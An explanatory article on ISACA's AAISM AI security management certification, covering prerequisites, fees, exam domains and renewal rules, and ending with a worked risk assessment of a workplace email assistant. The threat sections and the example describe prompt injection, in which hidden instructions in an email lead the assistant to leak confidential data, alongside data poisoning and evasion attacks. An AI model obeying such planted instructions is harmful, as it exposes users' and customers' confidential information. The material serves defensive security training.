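# The ISACA Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certification

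## What the AAISM is and where it fits among ISACA's AI certifications

The Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is a certification in managing the security of an organisation's artificial intelligence systems. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern information technology, launched it on 19 August 2025. Candidates must pass a multiple-choice exam and already hold one of two older security certifications, the CISM or the CISSP. ISACA intends it for people whose work includes writing an organisation's AI policies, checking the AI products it buys, choosing safeguards for the AI systems it runs, and dealing with security incidents that involve them.

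ISACA also offers AI certifications for auditors and risk professionals, and it is trying out another in AI governance. The three already on sale, including the AAISM, are add-ons to a qualification the candidate has already earned. The AAISM's value therefore depends a good deal on the CISM or CISSP that its holders already have.

### ISACA, the CISM and the CISSP

ISACA has served auditors for more than 55 years. Its oldest field is IT audit, the independent checking of whether computer systems and their safeguards work as they should. It now also covers security, risk and privacy. It had more than 195,000 members by April 2026, according to ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals to govern, assess and manage*. Besides certifying people, ISACA publishes COBIT, a framework for governing information technology. Pogorelec (2026), in *COBIT 7 adds AI risk scenarios to ISACA's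 governance framework*, reported the release of the latest version in November 2026.

The Certified Information Security Manager (CISM) is ISACA's certification for people who manage security programmes. Its exam covers security governance (who makes decisions about security, under what rules, and who answers for them), risk management, the security programme and incident management. ISACA asks for at least five years of experience in security work. Typical holders range from security analysts to chief information security officers.

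The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), offered by a different body, ISC2, covers security broadly rather than only its management. ISC2 (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit member organisation for cybersecurity professionals. It competes with ISACA to some extent and is preparing its own AI security certification. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) covered the plans in October.

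All of these are certifications, which ISACA distinguishes from certificates. A certificate, such as ISACA's AI Fundamentals, records that someone finished a course or passed a test, while a certification has to be maintained. ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?* describes passing the exam as "just the first step", after which the candidate must apply, accept a code of professional ethics and follow a continuing education policy. O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, gives the renewal period as three years. ISACA can revoke a certification if it finds that the holder cheated.

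### How the AAISM came about

When ISACA launched its AI certification for auditors in May 2025, it announced that a security counterpart would follow in the third quarter of the year, open to holders of the CISM or the CISSP. It also invited experienced holders of either certification to join a beta programme before the general release. The beta presumably worked like the one ISACA has described for a later credential, in which selected volunteers go through the programme early at a discount and ISACA uses their comments while it finishes the certification.

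ISACA said it created the AAISM because organisations were adopting AI tools faster than they could write policies for them. It wanted security professionals to be able to demonstrate that they could put AI into use in a company while keeping the risks under control. The certification therefore covers both protecting AI systems and using AI in security work, for instance to spot attacks sooner. ISACA's May 2025 brochure, *Secure the Potential of Enterprise AI*, gives the two nearly equal prominence.

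None of this explains why a CISM holder should need a second certification, given that the CISM already covers emerging technologies under risk management. The fullest answer is in ISACA's *Why AAISM Is the Next Step for CISMs*, a blog post by the risk analyst John Pouey. He grants that AI security shares its foundations with ordinary information security, which tries to keep data confidential, correct and available. His case rests on the places where familiar methods stop being enough:

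- **Integrity.** Conventional controls prevent unauthorised changes to data. Pouey argues that the data behind an AI system changes legitimately all the time, as the algorithms learn, so a control that only looks for unauthorised changes misses part of the risk.
- **Bias.** A system may draw on skewed data and pass the skew on in its outputs. Nobody has broken in, and the organisation still makes bad decisions.
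- **Privacy.** An AI system can learn from what people type into it and spread that information to other systems.
- **Maintenance.** Patching is not sufficient. Somebody has to keep verifying the algorithms and the data sets, and track performance measures, or the system may get worse over time.

The point about integrity is too sweeping, because many AI models in use do not learn continuously. Their internal parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. The maintenance argument still holds, because performance can drop when the data people feed a fixed model changes, or when a supplier replaces the model with another version. This argument is also the most relevant to a security manager's day-to-day work.

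The gap between the CISM and the AAISM may change. ISACA (2026) scheduled a new CISM exam, with a revised outline, for 3 November 2026, and Shepherd (2026), in *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current*, found that the association was speeding up revisions of its certifications and training in general. Adding more AI content to the CISM would leave less for an add-on like the AAISM to cover.

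ISACA explains its choice of prerequisites by calling the CISM and the CISSP the "pre-eminent security management credentials" and saying that the AAISM adds knowledge of AI to the practices they teach. Here ISACA is asserting the credentials' standing more than arguing for it, and the description fits the CISM better than the broader CISSP. Including the CISSP also makes the AAISM available to security professionals who have never held an ISACA certification, an obvious practical attraction that ISACA does not mention.

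In its launch announcement, ISACA also called the AAISM the "first and only credential of its kind". The claim applies only to certifications in security *management* centred on AI, not to courses and certifications in AI security more generally.

### The series so far

The Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) came first. *ISACA Launches Advanced AI Audit Certification* (Bramwell, 2025) reported its release on 21 May 2025. It is for experienced auditors, who learn to audit systems that contain AI and to use AI tools in their audits. At first, candidates needed one of three qualifications: ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), the Certified Internal Auditor, or the US Certified Public Accountant (CPA) licence. On 24 July ISACA added six accountancy qualifications and named the national accountancy organisations of Canada, Australia and Japan among their issuers. By May 2026 it accepted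 16 designations. Candidates who qualify through anything other than the CISA must work in IT audit or IT advice.

The AAISM followed in August 2025, and ISACA (2026) introduced the Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) on 15 April 2026. The AAIR covers managing AI risk from the first decision to adopt a system until the end of its use. Holders should be able to assess what might go wrong, recommend a response and explain it to the rest of the organisation. At launch, ISACA accepted 25 prior certifications, including the CISM, the CISSP, the CISA and its own risk certification, the CRISC (Certified in Risk and Information Systems Control).

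The next credential is the Advanced in AI Governance (AAIG). Maundrill (2026) reported in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* on 9 October that ISACA was taking applications for the beta and planned to launch the certification in early 2027, which would complete the series. In November, ISACA (2026) still listed it as a beta on its website.

| Credential | Launch | Intended for | Exam subjects | Candidates must already hold |
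|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | May 2025 | Experienced auditors | AI governance and risk; AI operations; AI auditing tools and techniques | CISA, or one of 15 other audit and accountancy qualifications |
| AAISM | August 2025 | Experienced security managers | AI governance and program management; AI risk management; AI technologies and controls | CISM or CISSP |
| AAIR | April 2026 | Experienced risk professionals | AI risk governance and framework integration; AI life cycle risk management; AI risk program management | One of 25 qualifications (number at launch), including CISM and CISSP |
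| AAIG | In beta; planned for early 2027 | People responsible for governing AI | AI governance | Could change before launch |

### An AI layer on each profession

ISACA's website lists each AI credential directly after an older one: the AAIA after the CISA, the AAISM after the CISM, the AAIR after the CRISC, and the AAIG after the CGEIT (Certified in the Governance of Enterprise IT). This order makes ISACA's plan fairly clear. It has added an AI credential for each of the professions it already certifies, rather than creating a new profession of "AI specialist" with its own entry route.

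Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, described governance's role somewhat differently when he spoke to journalists in Munich in October 2026. According to Maundrill, he called the governance certification, the AAIG, an "umbrella" over the work of security, audit and risk professionals. In that role, the AAIG would sit above the other three certifications and connect them. It is impossible to judge from a beta exam whether the AAIG will do this or be one more specialism alongside the rest.

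The layered design lets the exam go straight to AI, because candidates have already shown elsewhere that they know the basics. But in its comparison of certifications, ISACA asks for no experience beyond what the CISM or CISSP already requires, and says only that candidates should have "some" experience with AI systems. An AAISM holder therefore has years of experience in security, but not necessarily in AI.

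The design also excludes engineers who have spent years defending machine-learning systems but hold neither the CISM nor the CISSP, unless they earn one of them first. That is defensible for a credential in security management, but it means employers cannot infer from the lack of an AAISM that someone knows little about securing AI.

### Two prerequisites against twenty-five

ISACA is much stricter about who may take the AAISM than about who may take the AAIR. It has explained each exam's list of accepted qualifications, but not why the lists differ. ISACA says AAIR candidates need a prior qualification to show they know the foundations of IT risk, which the AAIR does not teach. The same reasoning, applied to the AAISM and security, would justify admitting holders of any sound security certification, but ISACA justifies the AAISM list only by the standing of the CISM and the CISSP.

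A likely explanation is that risk work is spread across more occupations. *ISACA launches AI risk certification amid governance gap* (Lagonsin, 2026) described the AAIR as aimed at practitioners in audit, risk, security, privacy and compliance. People in these fields hold very different qualifications. ISACA's web page supports this explanation, as it now lists 27 qualifying designations, 13 of them in accountancy. The total overstates the variety because several accountancy bodies appear twice, once for ordinary members and once for fellows.

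These lists can change. The AAIA's list grew from three qualifications to nine within about two months, and later to 16. ISACA's early questions and answers on the AAIR, from the time of its beta, listed only 12. The AAISM's list has stayed at two since its launch. ISACA could expand it too, but a security professional who holds neither the CISM nor the CISSP would be unwise to count on that.

A CISM or CISSP holder may take the AAISM or the AAIR, but neither certification gives access to the AAIA. Someone whose only certification is the CISA may take the AAIA or the AAIR, and someone with only the CRISC may take just the AAIR.

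### Where the subjects overlap

The exams for ISACA's AI credentials overlap more than their names suggest. Governance and programme management make up 31% of the AAISM exam and risk management another 31%, so 62% of a security exam covers subjects that also have their own ISACA credentials, existing or planned. The AAIR includes governance in one of its three subject areas, and the AAIA has an area called governance and risk. ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* describes that area as covering the governance and programme management of AI models and the management of their risks, which is close to the titles of two AAISM subject areas.

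Some of this overlap is unavoidable. A security manager cannot choose safeguards without first assessing risks, and an auditor cannot check a policy without knowing what a reasonable one contains. The credentials differ mostly in what the holder is supposed to do with the shared knowledge. If a hospital wants to buy an AI tool that summarises patients' notes, the security manager writes security requirements into the contract, verifies that the supplier meets them and prepares for a leak. The risk professional works out what a leaked or mistaken summary could cost the hospital, and recommends whether to accept that risk or reduce it. The auditor, who is from outside the project, looks for evidence that the safeguards work. All three need to understand how the tool handles data, which they would have studied for their exams.

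The most distinctive part of the AAISM is therefore the remaining 38%, on AI technologies and controls, which covers the security architecture of AI systems and the safeguards built into them. A CISM holder who already has the AAIR will find more new material there than in the other two areas. The AAIG will probably add to the overlap when it arrives, since the AAISM exam already opens with AI governance.

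## Qualifying for the AAISM, taking the exam and keeping the certification

The AAISM has one formal entry requirement, an active CISM or CISSP. A candidate who holds either can register at any time, has six months to take the exam, and after passing has five years to apply for the certification. The exam and application together cost US$509 for ISACA members and US$649 for everyone else. To keep the certification, holders must pay a yearly fee, earn at least 10 hours of continuing professional education (CPE) a year, and maintain their CISM or CISSP.

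### What ISACA requires and what it recommends

ISACA wants candidates to have "some" experience with AI, meaning experience assessing, implementing and maintaining AI systems. Its 2025 brochure lists this experience under "standards", together with the CISM or CISSP, the exam, and proven experience in security or advisory roles. A reader could easily take everything on the list for an entry requirement.

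ISACA appears to recommend AI experience for the AAISM rather than require it. *How to get AAISM certified* lists three steps: pass the exam, pay the application fee, and fill in the form. It does not mention proof of AI experience at any of them, so an employer who cares about that experience has to ask about it. CISM holders, however, must have at least three years of security experience, because ISACA (2025) waives at most two of the five years that the CISM requires.

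Candidates must have an active CISM or CISSP both when they register for the exam and when they apply for the certification. If it lapses after they pass the exam, they must restore it before applying.

### Registering and booking

Candidates register through an account on ISACA's website, under the name on their government identification. They must pay the whole exam fee before booking, and the earliest appointment is 48 hours after payment. PSI, the company that runs ISACA's test centres, offers appointments no more than 90 days ahead, so someone who has just registered cannot yet see dates in the second half of the six months.

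Most candidates can take the exam at a test centre or online with a remote proctor. ISACA does not allow remote testing for residents of India, mainland China or Hong Kong. These residents should look for a test centre within reach before they pay, because the fee is not refundable. Anyone planning to use a work laptop for the remote exam should talk to their IT department first, because the proctoring software includes a secure browser that many employers would block.

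Candidates can reschedule for free up to 48 hours before the appointment. After that, they must attend or lose the fee, according to *AAISM Certification Cost*, a July 2026 guide from the training company DestCert.

The six-month limit is easy to get wrong, especially for people who remember their CISM exam. ISACA gives CISM candidates twelve months and sells them six-month extensions for US$75. Candidates for the AAIA, the certification for auditors, also get twelve months, according to ISACA's candidate guide. ISACA mentions no extension for the AAISM, so a candidate who runs out of time will probably have to pay for the exam again. Registration never closes, so candidates can avoid this risk by studying first and registering when they are nearly ready.

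### The exam and its scoring

The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, an average of 100 seconds per question. ISACA's brochure lists the exam languages as English and Spanish.

The AAIA guide is the best source for the more detailed rules, as it covers an exam of the same length and describes several of its rules as common to ISACA's exams. Each AAIA question has four options, and the candidate picks the best one, which may mean choosing between two defensible answers. ISACA doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, so guessing is better than leaving a question blank. Candidates may take one break of up to ten minutes with the proctor's permission, but the exam timer keeps running.

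The AAISM pass mark is 450 on a scale from 200 to 800, according to *ISACA Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certification*, a course page from Trainocate, an ISACA-accredited training company in Malaysia. Trainocate checked the page's exam facts against ISACA's website on 23 October 2026. The scale and pass mark are the same in ISACA's AAIA guide.

A score on this scale is a *scaled score*, which means ISACA converts the number of correct answers into a figure that means the same on every version of the exam. In a hypothetical example, 60 correct answers on a slightly harder version might show as much knowledge as 63 on an easier one, so both would earn the same score. A score of 450 out of 800 does not mean that a candidate answered 56% of the questions correctly, because the scale starts at 200 and the number of correct answers that earns a 450 can change between versions. ISACA's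 exams also contain some trial questions that do not count towards the score.

Passing depends on the total score, so a candidate can make up for a weak domain with stronger results in others. ISACA also reports results for each domain. A provisional pass or fail appears on the screen at the end of the exam, and the official score follows within ten working days.

Someone who fails can retake the exam after 30 days, then must wait 90 days before a third attempt and another 90 before a fourth. ISACA allows four attempts in twelve months and charges the full fee each time, so two attempts cost a member US$918 and a non-member US$1,198.

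### Applying, and what it all costs

After receiving an official passing score, a candidate pays a US$50 processing fee and applies online. ISACA accepts applications for five years after the candidate passes. Waiting to apply delays the annual fee and the study hours, but the candidate cannot use the title in the meantime.

The table adds up the exam, the application and three annual fees, in US dollars.

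| | ISACA member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | 459 | 599 |
| Application | 50 | 50 |
| Three annual fees (20 or 35 each) | 60 | 105 |
| **Total** | **569** | **754** |

The exam prices come from DestCert and match those ISACA printed for the AAIA. The annual fee is less certain. ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?* gives US$20 for members and US$35 for others, as a single payment covering every Advanced certification a person holds, which would include the AAISM. But ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIR?*, about the newer risk certification, gives US$45 and US$85, with a discount from the third ISACA certification onwards. If ISACA charged AAISM holders those higher rates without the discount, the totals would be US$644 and US$904. The invoice, which ISACA sends in the third quarter, will show which rate applies.

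Members save US$185 over the three years in the table, which excludes membership dues. Joining ISACA only for the AAISM makes sense if three years of dues total less than US$185, or if the member discount on study materials makes up the difference.

ISACA does not require paid training, but preparation can easily cost more than the exam. According to DestCert, ISACA's review manual costs US$89 for members and US$105 for others, and its online course costs US$449 for members and US$549 for others. A member who buys both spends US$538, nearly doubling the total. In-person courses from other companies cost between US$2,500 and US$3,000. DestCert sells its own course, so it has an interest in making paid training look normal.

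### Study hours under the 2027 policy

Under new rules in ISACA's *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy* (2026), which take effect on 1 January 2027, an AAISM holder must earn and report at least 10 CPE hours every year and 30 over three years. Meeting the annual minimum in all three years also satisfies the three-year requirement. A holder cannot skip a year and make up the hours in the next.

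All 30 hours must match the exam content outline, which lists three domains and 22 job tasks and appears in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*. A course on negotiating or public speaking does not count towards them.

A CPE hour is 50 minutes of active participation, excluding breaks. In ISACA's example, a day of sessions runs from nine to five, or 480 minutes. Subtracting two 15-minute breaks and an hour for lunch leaves 390 minutes. Dividing by 50 gives 7.8, which rounds to 7.75 CPE hours at the nearest quarter. The yearly minimum of 10 CPE hours therefore takes 500 minutes of participation, or 8 hours and 20 minutes.

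Teaching is the quickest way to earn CPE hours. ISACA credits presenters with five times the length of a talk each of the first two times they give it, so a security manager who gives a new two-hour talk on AI incidents earns 10 hours, a year's worth. Courses, conferences and published articles also count if the subject fits, but blog posts do not. According to ISACA's *CPE Policy Changes for 2027*, suppliers' sales demonstrations will no longer count, although their case studies still can.

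The first reporting year starts on 1 January after certification. CPE hours earned between certification and the end of that calendar year can also count towards it, so someone certified in February has far more time than someone certified in December. Hours earned before certification do not count. For example, ISACA's *AAISM Online Review Course* carries 11 CPE hours, but a candidate who takes it to prepare for the exam can use them only for a certification they already hold, such as the CISM.

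### A three-year plan for a CISM holder

The CISM asks for much more: at least 20 hours a year and 120 over three years. From 2027, at least 90 of those must match the CISM's own exam outline, and up to 30 may be general professional development. ISACA lets one activity count towards several certifications if it fits each of them. A holder of both might repeat this pattern every year, with new subject matter each time:

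| Activity each year | AAISM hours | CISM hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-day workshop on AI security incidents (390 minutes) | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Webinars on checking AI suppliers (125 minutes) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Courses on general security management | 0 | 20 |
| Leadership course | 0 | 9.75 |
| **Total for the year** | **10.25** | **40** |
| **Total for three years** | **30.75** | **120** |

The workshop and the webinars count toward both the AAISM and the CISM. Over three years, 90.75 of the CISM hours match the CISM outline and 29.25 are general, so the plan meets both sets of rules. The holder studies for 120 hours, the same number the CISM alone requires.

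This works because incident response and supplier risk belong to both subjects. A course on how developers train and validate AI models fits the AAISM outline well but the CISM outline much less clearly, and ISACA's working groups decide what to accept. CISSP holders have to check with ISC2, which sets its own rules on which hours count.

### If the CISM or CISSP lapses

AAISM holders must keep their CISM or CISSP active after certification. ISACA lists "Maintain and hold an active qualifying certification" among the AAISM's requirements but does not say there what happens if a holder fails to do so. For the AAIA, ISACA says it revokes the credential if the holder does not keep up the certification they used to apply. DestCert's *A Complete AAISM Certification Renewal Guide on How to Maintain Your Credential* says only that the AAISM "could be affected".

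The new CPE policy makes this slightly less clear, because its general conditions for renewing Advanced certifications leave out the prerequisite. This looks more like an oversight than a rule change, so it is safer for holders to assume that losing the CISM or CISSP means losing the AAISM.

The AAISM wording, "an active qualifying certification", suggests that someone with both the CISM and the CISSP can drop either one and keep the AAISM. However, the AAIA rule requires holders to keep the certification they used in their application, so it would be wise to get an answer from ISACA in writing before dropping one. The same goes for a CISM holder who plans to leave the profession for a while and take nonpracticing status, which ISACA distinguishes from active status.

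### Audits, revocation and reinstatement

Every year ISACA picks a random sample of holders and asks them for written evidence of the hours they reported. Certificates of completion and attendance lists count if they show the holder's name, the organiser, the activity, the date and the number of hours. ISACA's policy is that holders keep these records for at least three years, while its AAIR page gives the period as 12 months after the end of each three-year cycle. Keeping each record for four years satisfies both.

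A holder can also complete the required hours but have too few on record. ISACA automatically adds hours from many of its own events to the holder's account, but they count only after the holder applies them to a particular certification. Hours and payment are due by 31 December.

ISACA revokes the certification of anyone who fails to meet the requirements or comply with an audit. The former holder must stop using the title and destroy the certificate, and normally has to pass the exam and apply again to regain the certification. They can also appeal, which is cheaper. ISACA says it can reinstate people in many cases if they supply any missing records and pay any overdue fees. It may add US$50 for each certification once the revocation is more than 60 days old, so someone who lost both the CISM and the AAISM could owe US$100 on top of the overdue fees.

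### Advice that is out of date or wrong

Some online advice would mislead candidates. Tech Jack Solutions lists the AAISM exam fee as US$760, which is the non-member fee for the CISM exam, and says ISACA certifications generally require 20 CPE hours a year. These errors might discourage a candidate, but they would not cause a holder to lose the certification.

DestCert's February 2026 renewal guide counts mentoring towards renewing the AAISM, which ISACA rules out in its new policy. The guide also suggests claiming hours for ordinary work, such as leading an AI governance project, if the holder documents it. ISACA's list of qualifying activities has no category for ordinary work, so a holder who relied on such hours could fail an audit.

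ISACA's own older material also needs checking. The 2025 brochure lists twelve months' access to the official practice questions, but ISACA's AAISM page now lists six. A candidate who buys the questions long before registering may lose access before the exam.

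## What the exam tests, with a worked example

The AAISM exam is mostly about managing the security of AI systems, and only a little about how developers build them. ISACA's exam content outline divides the subject into three domains and 13 subject areas. It also lists 22 supporting tasks that an AI security manager does at work. Many involve writing policies, overseeing other people's work or giving advice. In three more hands-on tasks, the manager designs and implements security testing, a security architecture, and safeguards (called *controls*).

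| Domain | Weight | Questions out of 90 | Subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance and program management | 31% | About 28 | Stakeholders, frameworks and regulation; strategies and policies; life cycle of AI assets and data; the AI security programme; continuity and incident response |
| AI risk management | 31% | About 28 | Risk assessment, thresholds and treatment; threats and vulnerabilities; suppliers |
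| AI technologies and controls | 38% | About 34 | Security architecture; AI life cycle; data controls; privacy, ethics, trust and safety controls; security controls and monitoring |

If ISACA spreads the questions evenly within each domain, which it does not promise to do, each of the three risk areas will have about nine questions and each governance area will have five or six. Questions about suppliers alone could then make up a tenth of the exam.

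Candidates should plan their study from the outline itself. ISACA's sales page for the official review manual leaves threats and vulnerabilities out of the risk domain and repeats a governance area in their place. Global Knowledge's *ISACA Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*, a training company's course page updated in October 2026, contains the same mistake. Anyone who studied from either list could miss the subject area covering attacks on AI.

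### Governance: policies, inventories and incidents

The governance domain tests whether a manager can decide who is responsible for AI in the organisation, write the rules for using it, and keep an inventory of AI systems and their data. It also tests whether the manager can prepare for incidents and for periods when an AI system is unavailable.

The inventory is harder to compile than an ordinary list of software. Destination Certification's study guide *What Is AAISM Domain 1* counts training data, documentation and model weights among the assets to track. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it behaves. A company that rents a model from a supplier will never see most of these assets, but it can record which model it uses, what data it sends to the model and who is accountable for the results.

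ISACA's *Free AAISM Practice Quiz* has 12 questions, which ISACA describes as equal in difficulty to those on the exam. One asks for the best first step towards aligning AI governance with business objectives. The correct answer is to write an AI charter that sets out roles, objectives and oversight. Two of the wrong answers, a policy on acceptable use and a set of risk indicators, are sensible but should come later. The third puts an internal auditor in charge of AI governance, which would leave the auditor checking their own work. A candidate who finds all four options plausible but doesn't know which should come first could easily get this wrong.

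The outline includes "industry frameworks" and regulatory requirements without naming any. The quiz mentions two laws, the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but only as examples in an explanation. Training companies publish longer lists of frameworks to learn, but these lists can't be confirmed from the outline.

### Risk management: thresholds, threats and suppliers

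A risk assessment estimates how likely something is to go wrong and how much harm it would do. The organisation compares the result with a *threshold*, the most risk it is willing to accept, and chooses a *treatment*. It can reduce the risk, avoid it by dropping the project, pass some of it to an insurer or supplier, or accept it. None of this is new to a CISM holder. What they have to learn is mainly how AI systems fail and how people attack them:

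- *Data poisoning* means tampering with the data a model learns from, so that it learns something false or harmful.
- *Prompt injection* means hiding hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of its user's.
- An *evasion attack* uses an input designed to make a model misjudge it, for instance a malicious file altered so that an AI scanner passes it as safe.
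- An *extraction attack* uses repeated queries to copy a model or recover the data behind it.
- *Model drift* is a decline in performance as the world moves away from the data the model learned from. It needs no attacker.

Data poisoning and prompt injection are easy to confuse but call for different responses. Poisoning usually happens before anyone uses the model, so the defence is to check where the data came from, and the repair may require retraining. Prompt injection happens during use and can work even on a sound model. The main defence is to limit what the model can read and do.

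Most companies buy their AI, so the manager must also set security requirements for suppliers and check that the suppliers meet them. In one quiz question, a company buying a customer service chatbot must choose the most important contract term. ISACA's answer is a clear statement of who is accountable for the chatbot's results and for security incidents. ISACA ranks this above monitoring dashboards and tools that explain the chatbot's answers, because neither establishes who is responsible when the chatbot harms someone.

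### Technologies and controls: the technical third

The largest domain covers secure AI system design, the stages of a model's life, and controls on the model's data, behaviour and outputs. A recurring principle is *least privilege*, which means giving a system access only to what it needs for its job. Destination Certification's *AAISM Domain 3 Explained* gives the example of an AI system that analyses customer support tickets, so it doesn't need to see financial records. The guide also recommends several layers of defence, because checking the questions people send to a model doesn't protect its training data.

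The life cycle includes choosing a model, training it and *validating* it, which means testing whether it works well enough for its purpose. Controls for privacy, ethics and safety address issues such as personal data and biased results. Supporting task 20 adds human oversight of an AI system's inputs and outputs. Reviewers check, among other things, the system's *explainability*, or how far someone can understand why it gave an answer, and its *robustness*, or how well it handles unusual or hostile inputs.

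Judging by the quiz, a candidate has to know what technical methods are for, but not how to carry them out. One question is about when developers should do *feature engineering*, which is turning raw data into a form a model can learn from, and the answer is during development. Another is about the main purpose of *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on deliberately deceptive inputs so that it learns to resist them.

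Some questions are imprecise. In one, candidates must choose the most effective metric for monitoring suppliers' AI, but the correct answer, using real-time tools that track anomalies, is a method rather than a metric. Another gives users' consent as the best way to address privacy concerns about a third-party AI application. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and employers often cannot rely on it because staff may not feel free to refuse.

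### What carries over from the CISM and the CISSP

Many of the AAISM's tasks are CISM tasks (listed in ISACA's *What is covered on the CISM exam?*) applied to AI. For incident handling, both exams' task lists give the same five steps in the same order: containment, notification, escalation, eradication and recovery.

| Subject | CISM task | AAISM task | What the AAISM adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and classification | 23 | 13 | AI assets and their data |
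| Managing risk | 26 | 4 | AI risks and their effect on the whole enterprise |
| Reassessing risk | 32 | 6 | AI-related reasons to reassess |
| Suppliers | 20, 21 | 9 | Requirements for products that contain AI |
| Investigating incidents | 37 | 15 | AI incidents, including reports that contracts require |
| Handling incidents | 38 | 16 | AI incidents |

Some other tasks have no close match. They include AI impact assessments (task 8), the security of data used to build and run AI (task 14), human oversight (task 20) and advice on the AI development life cycle (task 22). CISM holders could easily confuse task 8 with the *business impact analysis* they already know, because the names are similar. A business impact analysis covers what an interruption would do to the company, while an AI impact assessment also covers what a working system might do to other people, such as discriminate against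 them.

In late November 2026, after the date ISACA had set for its new CISM exam, the CISM outline on its website mentioned emerging technologies but still did not name AI. Some CISM questions may still involve AI, but the revised exam does not seem to cover much of the AAISM's content.

Todd Fitzgerald, a former chief information security officer who speaks at ISACA's conferences, wrote on ISACA's blog in *Why I Took AAISM and How I Prepared to Pass* that the study materials concentrated on the parts of the job specific to AI. He had expected recycled CISM material. His account is compatible with the overlap in the table, since a familiar task can require unfamiliar knowledge. He read the manual of about 200 pages three times but scored only 73% on the practice questions. After more study, he passed the exam, finishing with at least 45 minutes to spare.

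A recent CISSP holder may recognise more of the vocabulary. In April, ISC2 (2026) published guidance listing AI topics in its CISSP exam, including data poisoning, prompt injection, model drift, the security of AI suppliers, and least privilege for AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. ISC2 (2026) has since added basic AI concepts to its entry-level exam. The CISSP guidance refers to an exam outline that took effect in April 2024, so people who passed long before then may never have answered a question on these subjects.

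### An AI assistant that reads staff email

Suppose an engineering company wants to give its 600 employees an AI assistant that searches their email and shared documents, answers questions about them and drafts replies. The company and all the figures here are invented, but the AAISM part of ISACA Belgium's *ISACA Certification Updates* (2026), a session on 30 January, cited data leaks from real workplace assistants.

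The security manager starts with the inventory, a governance task (task 13). The inventory lists the assistant, its supplier, the model behind it, the data it can reach and the manager who owns the system. While classifying the data, the team finds a salary spreadsheet that someone shared with the whole company years ago. Nobody had noticed, but the assistant might now use it to answer any employee who asks what a colleague earns. The company corrects the file's permissions before continuing.

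Next, the company carries out an impact assessment (task 8), in which it considers harm to others as well as its own losses. Staff email contains sick notes and complaints about managers, and customers have sent in confidential drawings. The company also learns that some managers hope to use the assistant to compare job applicants, which could lead to discrimination and raise employment law issues. It prohibits that use and explains the ban in its staff training and acceptable use guidelines (task 21).

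The contract with the supplier is part of risk management (task 9). The company asks for these terms:

- The supplier may not train its models on the company's email or documents.
- It must report a security incident within 24 hours.
- It must give notice before it changes the model.
- It accepts responsibility for leaks caused by its own failures.

Task 9 also requires the manager to verify and monitor what the supplier does, so the company asks for independent test results before it signs the contract and again each year.

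The manager then identifies the threats (task 5). Prompt injection is the most serious, because anyone can send an employee an email and the assistant may read it. If the email contains hidden instructions, the assistant could follow them as if they came from the employee and reveal confidential information. Data poisoning is mainly the supplier's concern, since the company does not train the model.

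To decide whether the risk is acceptable (task 4), the manager estimates a 20% chance each year of a leak costing US$1.5 million. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of US$300,000 a year. This exceeds the company's threshold of US$100,000, so the company has to reduce the risk or drop the project.

The controls come from the technologies domain (tasks 10 and 12). The assistant can open only files that the employee using it may open, and it has no access to the legal department's mailboxes. A filter checks its answers for confidential data. An employee must approve every reply before it goes out, which is a form of human oversight (task 20). Before launch, the security team plants harmless instructions in test emails to see whether the assistant follows them (task 7). Together, these measures cost US$60,000 a year, and the manager estimates that they cut the chance of a leak to 5%.

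| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak each year | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of a leak | US$1,500,000 | US$1,500,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **US$300,000** | **US$75,000** |
| Yearly cost of controls | None | US$60,000 |

The controls cost US$60,000 and reduce the expected loss by US$225,000, which brings it below the US$100,000 threshold. The case for buying them is strong even if the estimates are poor, because they pay for themselves if they lower the chance of a leak by four percentage points. The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is much weaker. If a leak costs US$1.5 million, the expected loss passes the threshold once the chance of a leak exceeds about 6.7%, and nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 7% one for a system the company has never used.

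The calculation also has several limits. In a bad year the company would lose US$1.5 million, not US$75,000, and an exceptionally bad leak could cost far more. The calculation covers leaks but not wrong answers, such as a summary that omits a safety warning. It counts harm to employees and customers only if the company pays for it. The company must also obey privacy law, however small its expected loss. Finally, the calculation leaves out the time the assistant might save, which is the reason for buying it.

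Once the assistant is running, the manager needs metrics (task 18). Destination Certification advises measuring outcomes instead of activity. The share of test injections that succeed and the number of confidential files the assistant can reach by mistake would therefore be better metrics than the number of people who have attended training. If the share of successful injections rises, the 5% estimate was probably too low.

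Other changes, such as a new model from the supplier or a proposal to let the assistant send replies by itself, should also prompt a new assessment (task 6). If the assistant sent replies by itself, an employee would no longer check each one first. The assistant would also be closer to an AI agent, which *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes as a system able to decide and act with limited human supervision. NIST is developing security controls for agents, but managers may have trouble finding them because the project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST, 2025). NIST renamed it in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

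The example ends back in the governance domain, with the incident plan. Suppose an employee notices that a draft reply to one customer quotes another customer's contract. Under the handling process (task 16), the security team cuts off the assistant's access to email, alerts the system's owner and works out whom the company must notify. It then removes the cause, which might be a hostile email or a faulty permission, and repeats its tests before restoring access. The investigation (task 15) depends on logs showing what the assistant read and wrote, so the company must make sure before launch that the supplier keeps them.

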